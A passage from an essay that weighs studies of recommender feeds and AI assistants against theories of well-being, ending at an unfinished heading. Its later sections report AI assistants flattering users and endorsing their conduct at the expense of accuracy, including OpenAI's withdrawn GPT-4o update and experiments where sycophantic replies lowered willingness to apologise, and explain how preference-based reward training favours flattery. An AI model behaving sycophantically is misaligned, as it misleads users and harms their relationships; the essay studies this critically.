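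Regret also involves a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) define the regret from a recommended outing as the difference between what the person got out of it and what they would have got from their best alternative. Nobody can observe the outing the person didn't take, so Uğurel and Yabe tested their method on simulated travellers. A real user who regrets crossing town for a disappointing restaurant is only guessing that the nearby café would have been better.

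Platforms can also ask people about their values, such as whether they want to be well informed or to hear from people they disagree with, but turning the answers into a ranking is hard. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) describes one way to do this, using the example of making the articles in a news recommender more politically diverse. Stray and colleagues find that companies typically identify a concept such as clickbait or healthy conversation, collect labelled examples of it, train a model to recognize it, and use the results to adjust the ranking. The labels can misrepresent the original value in many ways. Stray and colleagues also warn that designers tend to notice the problems that affect themselves and their friends.

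What people say about their values can also depend on trivial things, such as the order of the questions. And they may sincerely endorse something that does little to motivate them when the time comes to act. *Recommendation and Temptation* describes how one of its authors ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally watched the film on a fifteen-hour flight. The wish to see it was probably real, but the author acted on it only when there was little else to do.

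### Limits and controls

Some people pay for an app that locks their phone at eleven o'clock. This is better evidence that they want to stop at eleven than a complaint would be, because they are giving up money to remove an option. It is also a problem for the view that people's choices always show what they want, since anyone who really wanted to stop at eleven could apparently do so for free.

But only people who foresee their own lapses will pay for a lock, so the people with the least insight into their habits will seem to have no problem. How much someone will pay also depends on how much money they have. And a person who pays for the lock at noon might pay just as much at midnight to remove it. Both payments reveal a preference, and we need a theory of well-being to say which preference matters more.

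Free tools provide similar evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that if more users switch on break reminders as a platform lengthens their visits, the longer visits are probably bad for them. A reminder gives the reflective self a chance to take over, so users who still want more will carry on, while those who were stuck will leave. If many leave at the first reminder, the content is probably very moreish. This again assumes that people leave because they have reflected, when some may leave because the interruption annoys them.

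Users can also tell a recommender directly what they want, for example with a button to show less of something. Stray and colleagues observe that the most troubling recommenders often have passive interfaces, such as endless feeds and videos that play automatically. People have fewer problems with search engines and online shops, where they express more clearly what they are looking for. But such controls help only the people who use them, which takes effort and foresight.

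### The cost of steering an algorithm

In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how much foresight a user needs. In one example, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she also loves a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening for longer. Her reflective self decides whether to accept a recommendation, but her impulsive self decides how long she listens. The algorithm is designed to maximise her listening time, and many other users do want the singer. If she always accepts the singer's songs, nothing prompts the algorithm to offer her anything else.

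She can teach it by refusing, but she then loses whatever she would have got from the song she skips. Suppose that a calm recommendation is worth *b* to her and the singer is worth *a*, which is less, and that one refusal is enough to change what the algorithm offers. Suppose also that she values each later recommendation at γ times the one before it, where γ is less than 1. Accepting the singer every time is then worth *a*/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting calm music from then on is worth γ*b*/(1 − γ). Refusing is therefore better only if γ is greater than *a*/*b*. Shirali expresses this as a planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. She gains by steering the algorithm only if

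horizon > *b*/(*b* − *a*)

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, she has to look more than five recommendations ahead. If the singer is worth 9, she has to look more than ten ahead. She therefore has to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she prefers, although she also loses less each time she accepts it. If she doesn't look that far ahead, going along with the algorithm is the better choice by her own short-sighted reckoning.

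Shirali finds that a button can reduce the burden, even if pressing it takes a little effort. Suppose the singer keeps her listening twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button reduces her payoff by 1. She can press it to show that she would rather have calm music and still accept the singer about half the time. This gives her 0.5 × 8 − 1 = 3, compared with 0 if she refuses the singer outright. She then needs to look ahead three and a half recommendations instead of five.

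These results come from a mathematical model, not from observing real users. Shirali assumes that people know how much each kind of item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves. A real user might have to refuse many times before the recommendations changed, or might not know whether her refusals had any effect. The burden could therefore be much heavier than in the model.

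People who steer a recommender also make their behaviour harder to interpret. Shirali cites studies in which people chose strategically in order to influence later recommendations. The woman skips a song she would have enjoyed in order to change what comes next, and a system that takes the skip as a sign of dislike will be wrong. It may then stop offering her the singer in the evenings too, when she has finished work and would love to listen.

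## Do recommender systems give people what they want?

Models of impulsive users show how a recommender could fail the people it serves, but not how often real recommenders do. Field studies can measure that only by comparing a recommender with an alternative. Researchers have compared ranked feeds with chronological ones, ordinary phone use with use under limits people set for themselves, and having an account with not having one. The answer depends partly on the comparison, because a ranked feed may be better for someone than a chronological feed but worse than going to bed early.

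### Rating the tweets

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 American Twitter users to rate tweets the company's algorithm had chosen for them (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The algorithm ranked tweets by predicting several kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked feed before the person could see them. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter, answering yes, no or indifferent.

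Overall, participants rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, where a standard deviation measures how widely the ratings vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the algorithm's feed would be rated higher than a random one from the chronological feed about 52 times in 100. For political tweets, participants rated the algorithm's selections 0.18 standard deviations lower, so one of these would be rated higher only about 45 times in 100.

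The political tweets the algorithm selected were also much angrier than those in the chronological feed, and they made readers angrier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms test their algorithms partly on whether users come back. But readers felt more of all four emotions in the survey: anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness.

Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. For the feed as a whole, both behaviour and ratings suggest that the algorithm gives people slightly more of what they want, but the two conflict for political tweets. Both kinds of evidence matter for an actual-desire theory that counts every desire, because someone may want to read a furious tweet while it is on the screen and also want to see fewer like it. An informed-desire theory can give more weight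 to the ratings, since people had read each tweet before they rated it. Neither kind of evidence is much use for a global theory, because wanting to see a tweet is not a preference about one's life as a whole.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten tweets each person had rated highest. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Attacks on those opponents remained about as common as in the algorithm's feed. When the researchers broke ties in the ratings by favouring less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without giving people more tweets from their own side. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of tweets might get different results.

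The audit has other limits. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, since people often follow accounts it has shown them. And nobody asked the participants whether they would rather have been doing something else.

### Changing what the feed favours

A newer study of the same platform, now called X, looks at people's values instead of their opinions of single posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) identified the basic human values expressed in the feeds of 715 American users and compared the values the algorithm amplified with those the users said they held. They found a mismatch and traced it to tensions in how people engage. This evidence is closer to what a global theory counts, because people's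 values partly reflect how they want to live. But reading a post that expresses ambition doesn't necessarily make someone's life more ambitious, so a mismatch in the feed is only indirect evidence that the user's life is going worse.

In a 2025 study in *Science*, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes up or down. People who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and those who saw more felt colder. The changes did not significantly affect how often people reposted or liked posts.

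This suggests that a platform can remove much of the hostility without giving users noticeably less of what they respond to. It does not show that the users were better off. On a desire theory, warmer feelings towards opponents benefit a person only if they satisfy a desire that person has. Someone who enjoys despising the other party may have lost something, though other people may have gained.

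In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia studied twenty Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much they wanted posts like them in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources, but did not engage with posts from those sources significantly more.

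The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. They also defined the gap broadly. A person had one if they engaged with low-quality news in the first feed and then gave that kind of post no more than one coin, so a single careless tap might be enough. Recommenders can also give a single tap a lot of weight. One participant said that liking a conspiracy post once had brought a flood of similar ones.

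Kim and colleagues then asked the participants to build a news feed for an imaginary person, such as a young activist or a young conservative, from a set of fifteen posts. Their feeds had more trustworthy sources at the top than a feed ranked by total engagement, and resembled that feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They also contained a similar mix of political views, whereas the feeds that Milli and colleagues simulated left out many opponents.

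The two results may differ because the participants were answering different questions. People may want an imaginary eighteen-year-old to hear from both sides and still prefer to hear from their own side. If so, the curated feeds are evidence of what the participants think is good for young people to read. That might interest an objective-list theorist, but a desire theorist needs to know what the readers want.

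### Using a phone more than one wants to

Even a feed full of posts people like can take up time they would rather spend on something else. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tried to measure how much of people's social media use comes from poor self-control. Their 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults covered six major services, including Facebook, Instagram and YouTube.

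Some participants were paid to use the services less for three weeks. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day during that period, and their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended. This suggests that using social media is partly a habit, so using it less now makes people want it less later. Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use. They weren't paid to use the tool, but they spent 22 fewer minutes a day on the services over twelve weeks.

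Like the app that locks a phone at eleven, the limits are evidence that people wanted to use the services less, and better evidence than complaints. *Hooked on your smartphone?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, adds that participants said they were less likely to lose sleep or use their phones to procrastinate.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use. For someone who spends two hours a day on these services, that would be about 37 minutes. In a 2026 policy brief on the experiment, also called *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song again put the share at about one-third.

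The estimate depends on treating the desires people have when they plan ahead as the ones that count, much as Kleinberg and colleagues treat the desires of the reflective self. This is compatible with a global theory if the limits express a settled view of how the person wants to live. An informed-desire theory also gives a reason to count these desires, because the participants were partly unaware of their self-control problems and paid little attention to how habits form. Some would presumably have wanted to use the services less if they had understood both.

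On a summative theory that counts every desire, we would need more evidence to call the 37 minutes a loss, because they also satisfied many momentary desires. On a theory of genuine attraction, it matters whether people enjoyed those minutes or merely felt unable to stop, and the estimate doesn't distinguish between these. On the model's assumptions, people would choose the other 69 per cent of their time on social media even with perfect self-control.

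### Paying people to leave

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Gentzkow and two co-authors paid Facebook users about $100 each to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with a control group, these users spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and reported slightly higher well-being. Afterwards, they used Facebook less than before and asked for less money to give it up again.

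A larger 2025 study by Allcott and colleagues followed more than 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users around the 2020 election. Some deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control group did so for only one. Facebook users in the six-week group improved by 0.060 standard deviations more than the control group on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety, and Instagram users by 0.041.

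These improvements in mood are small. Mood matters directly to hedonists, but it matters to desire theorists only insofar as people want to feel better. Most people want to be less anxious, so the improvement counts for something, but someone may reasonably accept a slightly worse mood to keep up with a sister abroad.

The prices that people asked for in 2018 are more informative to a desire theorist. After a month away, people know what their evenings are like without Facebook. If they then ask for less money to leave, this suggests that some of them had overestimated how much they wanted it. But they still asked for money, so on an informed-desire theory Facebook seems to benefit them, though less than they had thought. This assumes that the payment measures what they would miss, and some of it may instead reflect the inconvenience of being off Facebook while everyone else is still on it.

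### Platforms that users wish did not exist

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested this possibility in experiments with college students who used TikTok and Instagram. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while other students kept theirs. They also asked how much each student would pay, or need to be paid, for other students to deactivate too. The students had a financial incentive to answer truthfully.

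In a 2023 draft of the paper, the average TikTok user needed $59 to leave alone but would have paid $28 for everyone to leave together. The figures for Instagram were $47 and $10. If we take the present situation as zero, the results for TikTok look like this:

| | Value to the average user |
|---|---|
| Everyone is on TikTok | 0 |
| The user leaves and the others stay | −$59 |
| Everyone leaves | +$28 |

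Going without TikTok is therefore $87 worse when other students are still using it than when nobody is. The usual measure of consumer benefit is the difference between the first two rows, a gain of $59 from having an account. Bursztyn and colleagues instead compare the first row with the third and find a loss of $28. They call this a product market trap because active users keep using a product they would prefer not to exist.

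No record of clicks could reveal this preference. A student who wishes none of her friends were on TikTok, but opens it every hour because they will be talking about it, behaves just like one who would miss it even if nobody else used it. A recommender that learned from her behaviour could show her better and better videos without ever satisfying that wish.

Both facts are compatible with an actual-desire theory. The account is good for her while her friends have theirs, and she would be better off if none of them had one, provided that what she would pay reflects the desires she would have in each situation. An informed-desire theory probably implies the same, since students know these platforms well. Pallies would add that if she uses the app only to avoid being left out, using it merely prevents a loss. Her case resembles that of the app that makes its users uneasy whenever they put it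 down, except that other people cause her unease.

The students had to imagine a campus without TikTok and may have imagined it wrongly. Some may also have been willing to pay because they thought removing TikTok would be good for other people, in which case their willingness to pay is weaker evidence of their own well-being. These preferences also concern only four weeks, which may be too short for them to count under a global theory.

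### A bedtime reminder that kept people up

Platforms sometimes try to help users who stay on too long. In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked twenty-eight celebrities to record brief, friendly messages telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. The platform promoted these videos between one and five in the morning to a randomly chosen tenth of its users, and *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports the results.

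The researchers analysed 200,000 people, half from the group that received the promotion and half from the control group. During the campaign, the promotion group used the app 14.75 per cent more than the control group between one and five in the morning, and 2.18 per cent more overall. Only about 18 per cent of the promotion group had a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2 per cent of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that, among people who received a reminder because of the promotion, late-night use nearly doubled. The platform stopped promoting reminders to each person once one had appeared, yet eight weeks after the campaign the group's late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher.

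Luo and colleagues think the reminder accidentally helped the recommender identify what people wanted. In their explanation, the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The campaign showed these users one, and the system learned from their response. After the campaign, their feeds contained more videos about games, anime, sports and celebrities, and users watched a larger share of the videos the system offered them.

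The randomised comparison is good evidence that the campaign increased use, but the explanation is less certain. It would be surprising if such small changes in the feeds kept people up so much longer. Games, which gained the most, rose from about 3.9 to 4.1 per cent of recommended videos, and celebrity entertainment rose by less.

The explanation also assumes that people who watch more have found more of what they want. Luo and colleagues describe the new feeds as better matched to users' preferences, but nobody asked the users whether they agreed. One user may have gained a real pleasure by discovering late at night that she loves anime, while another may have meant to sleep but found the feed harder to put down. The study doesn't show how many people were in each position, so we can't use any version of the desire theory to judge whether the campaign's effect was good for them.

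### The job one wants and the job one can get

Recommenders can also fail people who know what they want. A list of ideal jobs does not satisfy someone's desire for such a job if none of the employers would hire them. Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with the French public employment service in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*.

They started with two recommenders. One ranked vacancies by how well they matched job seekers' stated search criteria, such as occupation, pay and distance from home. The other ranked them by the person's chances of being hired, which it predicted from past hires. On average, the vacancy that best matched a person's criteria ranked 4,403rd by chances of being hired, and the vacancy the person was most likely to get ranked 2,027th by match with the criteria.

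Bied and colleagues argue that a good recommender should multiply three things: the chance that the person applies, the chance that they are hired if they apply, and how much they gain on average from a job they applied for and got. With invented numbers, three vacancies might compare like this:

| | Chance of applying | Chance of being hired | Gain if hired | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
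| Museum curator | 40% | 2% | 38 | 0.30 |
| Archive assistant | 30% | 10% | 36 | 1.08 |
| Warehouse packer | 2% | 30% | 30 | 0.18 |

A recommender that ranked jobs by how much the person wanted them would put the museum first, and one that ranked them by the chance of being hired would put the warehouse first. But the archive is the best recommendation. Applications alone are also a poor guide, because they show that a person thought a job was worth applying for, but not how much they stood to gain.

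The researchers tested several rankings in two experiments, with 18,947 participants in 2022 and 30,973 in 2023. Each participant received ten vacancies. In 2022, a ranking that combined the two original recommenders got the best ratings and about 15 per cent more clicks than the one based on search criteria. In 2023, the best new systems also learned from past applications, and people were about twice as likely to apply for the jobs these systems recommended as for those chosen by the search criteria.

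We can't tell from these experiments whether anyone ended up better off. Every participant received recommendations, so there was no comparison group without them. The first experiment led to only three hires, and the second led to too few to show which system was best. Bied and colleagues instead estimated the benefit from their model, which assumes that people apply when a job is worth it to them.

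The search criteria are also an imperfect record of what people want. The employment service decided how much each criterion counted, and gave a weight of only 6.6 per cent to the lowest wage a person would accept. A person who cared mostly about pay could therefore get a poor list even though they had stated their preferences clearly. This may partly explain why the other rankings did better.

The combined approach still fits an actual-desire theory well, because people benefit from getting what they want, and that depends on what they can get. It fits an informed-desire theory too, since many people don't know their chances. But a recommender that always favoured attainable jobs might lead people to stop wanting the others. If the aspiring curator came to love the archive, her change of desire could be as reasonable as the basketball player's turn to coaching. It would be more troubling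 if employers were rejecting her unfairly, because the system would learn from their past decisions and steer her away from jobs she should have been able to get.

### Gains from personal rankings

The evidence of benefit is clearer in online shopping. Robert Donnelly and colleagues used a large field experiment at an online retailer to compare personalised rankings with the same bestseller list for everyone. According to Uğurel and Yabe, the study found that personalisation brought consumers substantial but uneven gains.

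Donnelly and colleagues estimated these gains from what people searched for and bought, so the result still relies on revealed preference. But the inference from choice to desire is safer here than it is for a video feed. Buying something costs money and usually takes some thought, while a feed can play the next video without the viewer choosing it. The shopper is also already looking for something, and a ranking that helps her find it helps satisfy a desire she already had. On an actual-desire theory, this is a benefit unless she soon stops wanting what she bought or can't afford it. The estimate doesn't measure how shoppers felt about their purchases a year later.

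### Do people only say what they think they should?

Much of the case against engagement ranking relies on people saying they want something different. A sceptic can reply that people say they want serious news and early nights because those are respectable things to want, and that their behaviour shows what they really want. On this view, a platform that followed their stated preferences would give them a worse feed to flatter their self-image.

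The Twitter audit provides some evidence that participants weren't merely trying to look good. If they had been, we would expect them to reject attacks on their political opponents, but such attacks remained about as common in the feed based on their ratings. Participants seem to have been willing to admit to at least one unflattering preference.

Kim and colleagues asked people to build a feed for someone else partly to reduce this bias. That probably makes participants less defensive about their own habits, but they still face pressure to give a respectable answer, such as recommending good journalism to an imaginary teenager. Evidence from actions is more convincing. People in Allcott and colleagues' experiment used the time limits rather than only complaining about their phones, and the students in Bursztyn and colleagues' experiments had money at stake.

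These replies show that many people sincerely want something other than what they click on, but they don't show that getting it would be good for them. A person can set a time limit because she would love to read in the evenings, or because she thinks respectable people don't watch videos for three hours. Both wishes are sincere, but if only genuine attraction counts, satisfying the second does her no good unless something about the quieter evening appeals to her. The sceptic is then partly right, because a feed of what people feel they ought to read could appeal to them as little as the entomology textbook did to Henry.

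Researchers could test this by asking people who have changed their feeds or set limits both whether they approve of the result and whether they like it. If they approve but keep looking forward to the end of the experiment, the change has probably satisfied their sense of duty more than it has benefited them.

The table lists a verdict on each main finding. "Actual desires" refers to a summative theory that counts every desire, and "undecided" means that the evidence doesn't settle the facts on which the theory's verdict depends. The study by Kim and colleagues is too small and selective to support a verdict.

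| Finding | Actual desires | Informed desires | Genuine attraction | Global desires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users rate Twitter's ranked feed slightly above a chronological one (Milli and colleagues) | Slight benefit | Slight benefit | Undecided | Undecided |
| Users rate its political tweets lower (Milli and colleagues) | Undecided | Slight harm | Undecided | Undecided |
| Poor self-control causes about a third of social media use (Allcott and colleagues) | Undecided | Harm | Undecided | Harm |
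| Users want payment to leave Facebook, but less after a month away | Benefit | Smaller benefit | Undecided | Undecided |
| Many students would prefer that nobody used TikTok or Instagram (Bursztyn and colleagues) | Harm | Harm | Undecided | Undecided |
| Sleep reminders led to more late-night viewing (Luo and colleagues) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| Job seekers respond better when rankings combine what they want with what they can get (Bied and colleagues) | Likely benefit | Likely benefit | Undecided | Undecided |
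| Personalised shop rankings help people find things to buy (Donnelly and colleagues) | Benefit | Undecided | Likely benefit | Undecided |

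## Do AI assistants give people what they want?

People tell an AI assistant in words what they want, while a recommender has to infer it from their taps and viewing time. That should make it easier for the assistant to help them. But people usually ask for something as a means to a further goal, and an answer can please them without bringing them closer to that goal.

Suppose a man has quarrelled with his sister because he missed her birthday dinner to watch a football match. He wants to make up with her, so he describes the quarrel to an assistant and asks for an honest opinion on whether he was wrong. Whether he likes the answer, whether it is honest, and whether it helps him make up with her are separate questions. Flattery could please him without being honest or helping him make up with her. A harsh answer could be honest but make him so defensive that he never calls her.

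On most desire theories, the honest opinion does him no good in itself if he wanted it only to help him reconcile. His pleasure in being told he was right may count, since people often want approval for its own sake. If he wanted only comfort, the flattering answer gives him what he wanted.

### Rating an answer before acting on it

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It can result from training an assistant on people's comparisons of answers. The reward model, which learns to predict those comparisons, usually turns the share of raters who prefer answer A to answer B into a difference between two scores:

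score of A − score of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B)

A narrow majority of raters can produce an assistant that flatters almost everyone. If 55 per cent of raters prefer a flattering answer to a candid one, the difference between the two answers' scores is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training then makes the assistant more likely to give the higher-scoring answer, but limits how far its behaviour can move from where it started. In a standard form of this training, the odds of giving the flattering answer instead of the candid one are multiplied by e^(difference/β), where a smaller β means a looser limit. If the assistant began by giving the two answers equally often and β is 0.05, it ends up flattering about 98 per cent of the time.

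Raters also judge an answer before anyone has acted on it. Suppose that the man has a 45 per cent chance of making up with his sister if he reads the flattering answer and a 60 per cent chance if he reads the candid one, and that he does so at once or not at all. His desire to be on good terms with her has a strength of 10 and counts once a week, so it contributes 4.5 − 5.5 = −1 a week on average after the flattering answer and 6 − 4 = +2 after the candid one. With invented strengths, a summative theory scores the answers like this:

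| | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to hear that he was right, strength 3, counted once | +3 | −3 |
| Wants to be on good terms with his sister, average per week | −1 | +2 |
| Total after one week | +2 | −1 |
| Total after two weeks | +1 | +1 |
| Total after ten weeks | −7 | +17 |

The flattering answer would get the higher rating on the day, and it would also do better in a study that lasted a week. A paid rater who judges an answer about a stranger's quarrel never learns how the quarrel ended.

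### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

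A small change in the balance between signals can do this. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 5 points above the candid one. Training will favour flattery once the thumbs signal has more than three-eighths of the total weight. These figures are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones.

Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, so it changed the model's instructions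 that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Users' feedback after the release helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw the update, so the company did not simply overrule users who wanted flattery. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help if people grow tired of flattery, but not if the flattery changes what satisfies them.

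OpenAI's account is useful evidence of how a company can mistake what users like for what benefits them, but it doesn't show how much each change contributed. OpenAI called the account an early assessment and published no measurements with it.

### Advice about a quarrel

Experiments give better evidence of what sycophantic advice does to people. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Readers had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51 per cent of cases on average. The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure may not describe current assistants.

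The researchers then ran three experiments, two of which had appeared in a 2025 preprint, with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written it. In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic assistant or one that disapproved of their behaviour.

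After these live conversations, people who had talked to the sycophantic assistant rated themselves more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point, or 10 per cent. In the imagined conflicts, this willingness fell by 28 and 21 per cent. Neither the tone of the reply nor its supposed author significantly changed these results. Yet across the three experiments, participants rated the quality of the sycophantic answers roughly 9 to 15 per cent higher and were more willing to come back for similar advice.

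So people liked the answers that made them less inclined to reconcile. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended, not whether they later apologised. They also compared agreeing replies with disapproving ones rather than neutral ones, because participants often took neutral replies as agreement. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologise, rather than flattery making them less willing.

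Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, provide some support for this explanation. Their neutral assistant presented several points of view and used no validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make them blame the other person more, or see that person's side less well, than a neutral one did. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that agreement alone may do less harm than the first experiments imply.

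It is also uncertain whether making up would have been good for the participants. The Reddit readers voted on who was at fault, not on whether the poster still wanted the friendship. On a desire theory, a man who mistreated a friend he no longer cares about may lose nothing by not apologising, even if he owes the friend an apology.

### Friends who take more effort

An assistant that always agrees might also affect how its users feel about other people. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an assistant had twelve conversations with it about personal matters over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where a person might be about to do something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

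Over the three weeks, people who used the sycophantic assistant rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for those who used the neutral one. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The sycophantic group felt almost as well understood by the assistant as by the people in their lives, a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Statistically, this narrower gap accounted for about two-fifths of the difference in satisfaction.

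The main comparison was with another assistant, so this result doesn't show that people would have enjoyed their friends' company more if they had used no AI. The difference is also small, and the researchers preregistered the measure only as exploratory.

On a desire theory, a lower rating could mean two different things. These people may now want more strongly to be understood, and their friends frustrate that desire, which would be a real loss. Or they may want and get the same things from their friends as before but use a higher standard when they rate their satisfaction in a survey, in which case they have lost nothing that the theory counts. The shopper who stopped minding poor service is the reverse case, since her rating rose although the service had not improved.

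Another of the team's experiments shows that liking an answer can differ from finding it useful. Five hundred people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, without being told which was which, and chose one to go on talking to. The 54.6 per cent who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

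This choice is good evidence that they wanted to continue the conversation. It is weaker evidence that they wanted flattery instead of good advice, because they had exchanged only a few messages with each assistant and couldn't have tried what it recommended. They may also have come for company. But in a separate survey by the same researchers, people said they valued emotional support more from someone close to them than from an AI system. Someone who prefers a friend's sympathy can still enjoy an assistant's when no friend is around.

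### Liking it less and missing it more

Some assistants try to befriend their users as well as agree with them. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied how people's reactions to such an assistant change over time. They created five versions of a language model by adjusting its internal computations. The versions ranged from a cold one that was formal and avoided any personal relationship to a warm one that joked, claimed to have feelings and talked about itself. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

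At first, people rated the versions that sought a relationship 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than those that avoided one. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People never found the warmer versions more helpful. They found a moderately warm version most appealing, and more intense friendliness put them off.

Yet people who used the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on average when their conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also came to feel less understood by the assistant. Kirk and colleagues compare this to Berridge's finding that wanting can change independently of liking. They also report no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health from four weeks of use.

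The comparison is suggestive, but sadness at losing something isn't the compulsive pull Berridge studied. People are also sad at the end of a good holiday. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their daily conversations, so it may partly reflect ordinary sadness at saying goodbye.

On Pallies's theory, it matters whether people are still attracted to the conversations or only averse to losing them. If a man no longer looks forward to talking to his assistant but would be miserable without it, each conversation only prevents a loss. The warmer assistant would then have left him worse off than if he had never started using it, because he now has something to lose. The average participant probably wasn't in this position. People still found the warmer versions somewhat more engaging after a month, so the conversations presumably still appealed to some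 of them.

### Loneliness and heavy use

Researchers at MIT and OpenAI looked more directly at loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for four weeks, with instructions to spend at least five minutes on it each day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type or use one of two voices, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

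On average, participants were slightly less lonely at the end of the trial, but they socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so either change might have happened anyway, for example because of the time of year.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for participants' starting levels. This doesn't show that longer use made them lonelier, because they chose how long to talk. Someone whose friend moves away in the second week may become lonelier, talk to the chatbot more as a result, and benefit from the conversations. The average participant spent only about five minutes a day on the chatbot, and nobody averaged more than half an hour, so we also can't learn much from the trial about people who talk to a companion all evening.

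The first version of the paper reported that people who spoke to the chatbot were less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. But the effects were small, and the analysis adjusted for time spent with the chatbot, which depended on whether people typed or spoke. That adjustment can bias the comparison even though people were randomly assigned, so we shouldn't rely on the result much.

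Most people want not to be lonely, so a real change in loneliness would matter on nearly every version of the desire theory. But people often want something more specific, such as being close to other people. A chatbot that makes someone feel less lonely does not satisfy that desire, though it may satisfy another of her desires.

### Handing over a decision

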